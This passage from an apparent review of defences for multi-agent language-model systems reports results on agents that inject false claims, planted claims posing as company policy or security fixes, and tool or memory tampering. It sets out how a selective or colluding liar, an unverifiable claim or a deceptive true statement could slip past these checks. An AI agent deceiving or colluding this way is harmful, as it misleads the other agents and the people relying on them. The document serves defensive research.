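When the group was under attack, the defence lowered the hallucination rate from 11.8 to 7.2 per cent and raised accuracy from 81.2 to 86.7 per cent. The outside checks contributed most, lowering the hallucination rate to 8.9 per cent on their own. A stricter cut-off of 10 per cent lowered the rate to 6.1 per cent, but it switched off nearly two of the six agents on average, and accuracy was 84.1 per cent. The group with the full defence used about 10 per cent more text than the undefended group.

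Some of these attacks simulated deliberate liars. When one of the six agents injected false claims, the defence cut the hallucination rate from about 13 per cent to 7 or 8 per cent, depending on the table in the paper. When two agents injected matching claims, it cut the rate from 9–10 per cent to about 6 per cent. The defence also helped when the checker was biased towards accepting false claims, which is surprising because the weights depend on that checker.

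A more selective liar would be harder to stop. Suppose an agent makes 19 true claims and one false one, on the point that matters. Even if the checker catches the lie, only 5 per cent of the agent's claims are false, which is well below the cut-off. With λ = 5, the agent keeps 80 per cent of its weight. If the lie is about something the checker cannot look up, such as today's stock, the agent loses no weight at all.

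### Tracing each claim to its source

As a defence against error cascades, Xie and colleagues propose checking individual claims instead of agents. The defence intercepts every message between agents. A language model splits the message into single claims, and a second program compares each one with a record of claims the system has already confirmed.

- A claim that follows from the record is green and goes through.
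- A claim that contradicts the record is red. The message goes back to its sender with the conflicting evidence and an instruction to rewrite it.
- Any other claim is yellow. Depending on the mode, the system either checks it against a knowledge base or forwards it with a warning that it is unconfirmed.

The record also stores where each claim came from and what it depends on, so an auditor can later find the agent that introduced an error. The researchers tested the system with planted false claims, some of which were written to look like company policy or urgent security fixes. The table gives averages for three frameworks, with a simpler defence for comparison.

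| Defence | Yellow claims it checks | Final product free of the planted claim | Free of it and usable | Tokens per good result | Time per good result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast mode | None | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 seconds |
| Balanced mode | Those from hubs | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 seconds |
| Strict mode | All | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 seconds |
| Agents review their own messages | – | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 seconds |

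Strict mode uses nearly three times as many tokens as fast mode for a gain of five percentage points. Some results were also below the averages. In the LangGraph framework, fast mode kept out only 58 per cent of claims presented as company policy, and no mode kept out more than 77 per cent of those presented as security fixes. Sending messages back was essential. When the researchers turned that step off but kept the labels, only 3 per cent of final products were free of the planted claim, about the same as with no defence.

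The planted claims simulated an attack, so these results apply to lies as well as errors, but only to lies prepared in advance. Xie and colleagues did not test a liar that adapts to the system's responses. A supplier's lie about its own stock would probably stay yellow because no knowledge base covers that stock, but the buyer would at least see the warning. The system could mark a true but misleading claim green, such as the supplier's boast about its past deliveries. If a false claim entered the confirmed record, the system would treat later corrections as contradictions and send them back.

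### Recording why an agent believes something

A receiver can also keep such a record for itself. Li and colleagues, who described how agents mistake stored errors for corroboration, propose storing each belief with its strength, its uncertainty, the evidence for it, the reliability of its source, and a score for how easily it could be manipulated. A "cognitive firewall" would then block any large change of belief that rests more on emotive framing than on evidence.

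Agreement among other agents counts only to the extent that they seem independent, have evidence and show no sign of coordination. It counts for less whether they are honest agents repeating the same stock record or sellers vouching for one another.

The proposal also addresses deception through true statements, which fact-checking cannot catch. In the party game Werewolf, villagers try to identify the wolves among them. A wolf may correctly accuse another wolf to win the villagers' trust. If reputation were based on accuracy, the accuser's would rise. Under the proposal, the villagers would accept that the accused player was a wolf without concluding that the accuser is on their side. They would still have to suspect the accuser's motive, and the language model that updates their beliefs could misjudge it.

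The evidence is preliminary. Li and colleagues ran simulations based on assumed probabilities and tested a prototype of the firewall on two benchmarks. On 1,013 cases of deception involving images and text, it reduced unsafe responses from 68 to 8 per cent and wrongly blocked 1 per cent of harmless ones. On 400 cases in which an attacker tampered with an agent's tools or memory, the agent chose a malicious tool 6.5 per cent of the time without the firewall and never with it. Both benchmarks measured how single agents responded, so they did not test whether the discount for agreement works against colluding agents.
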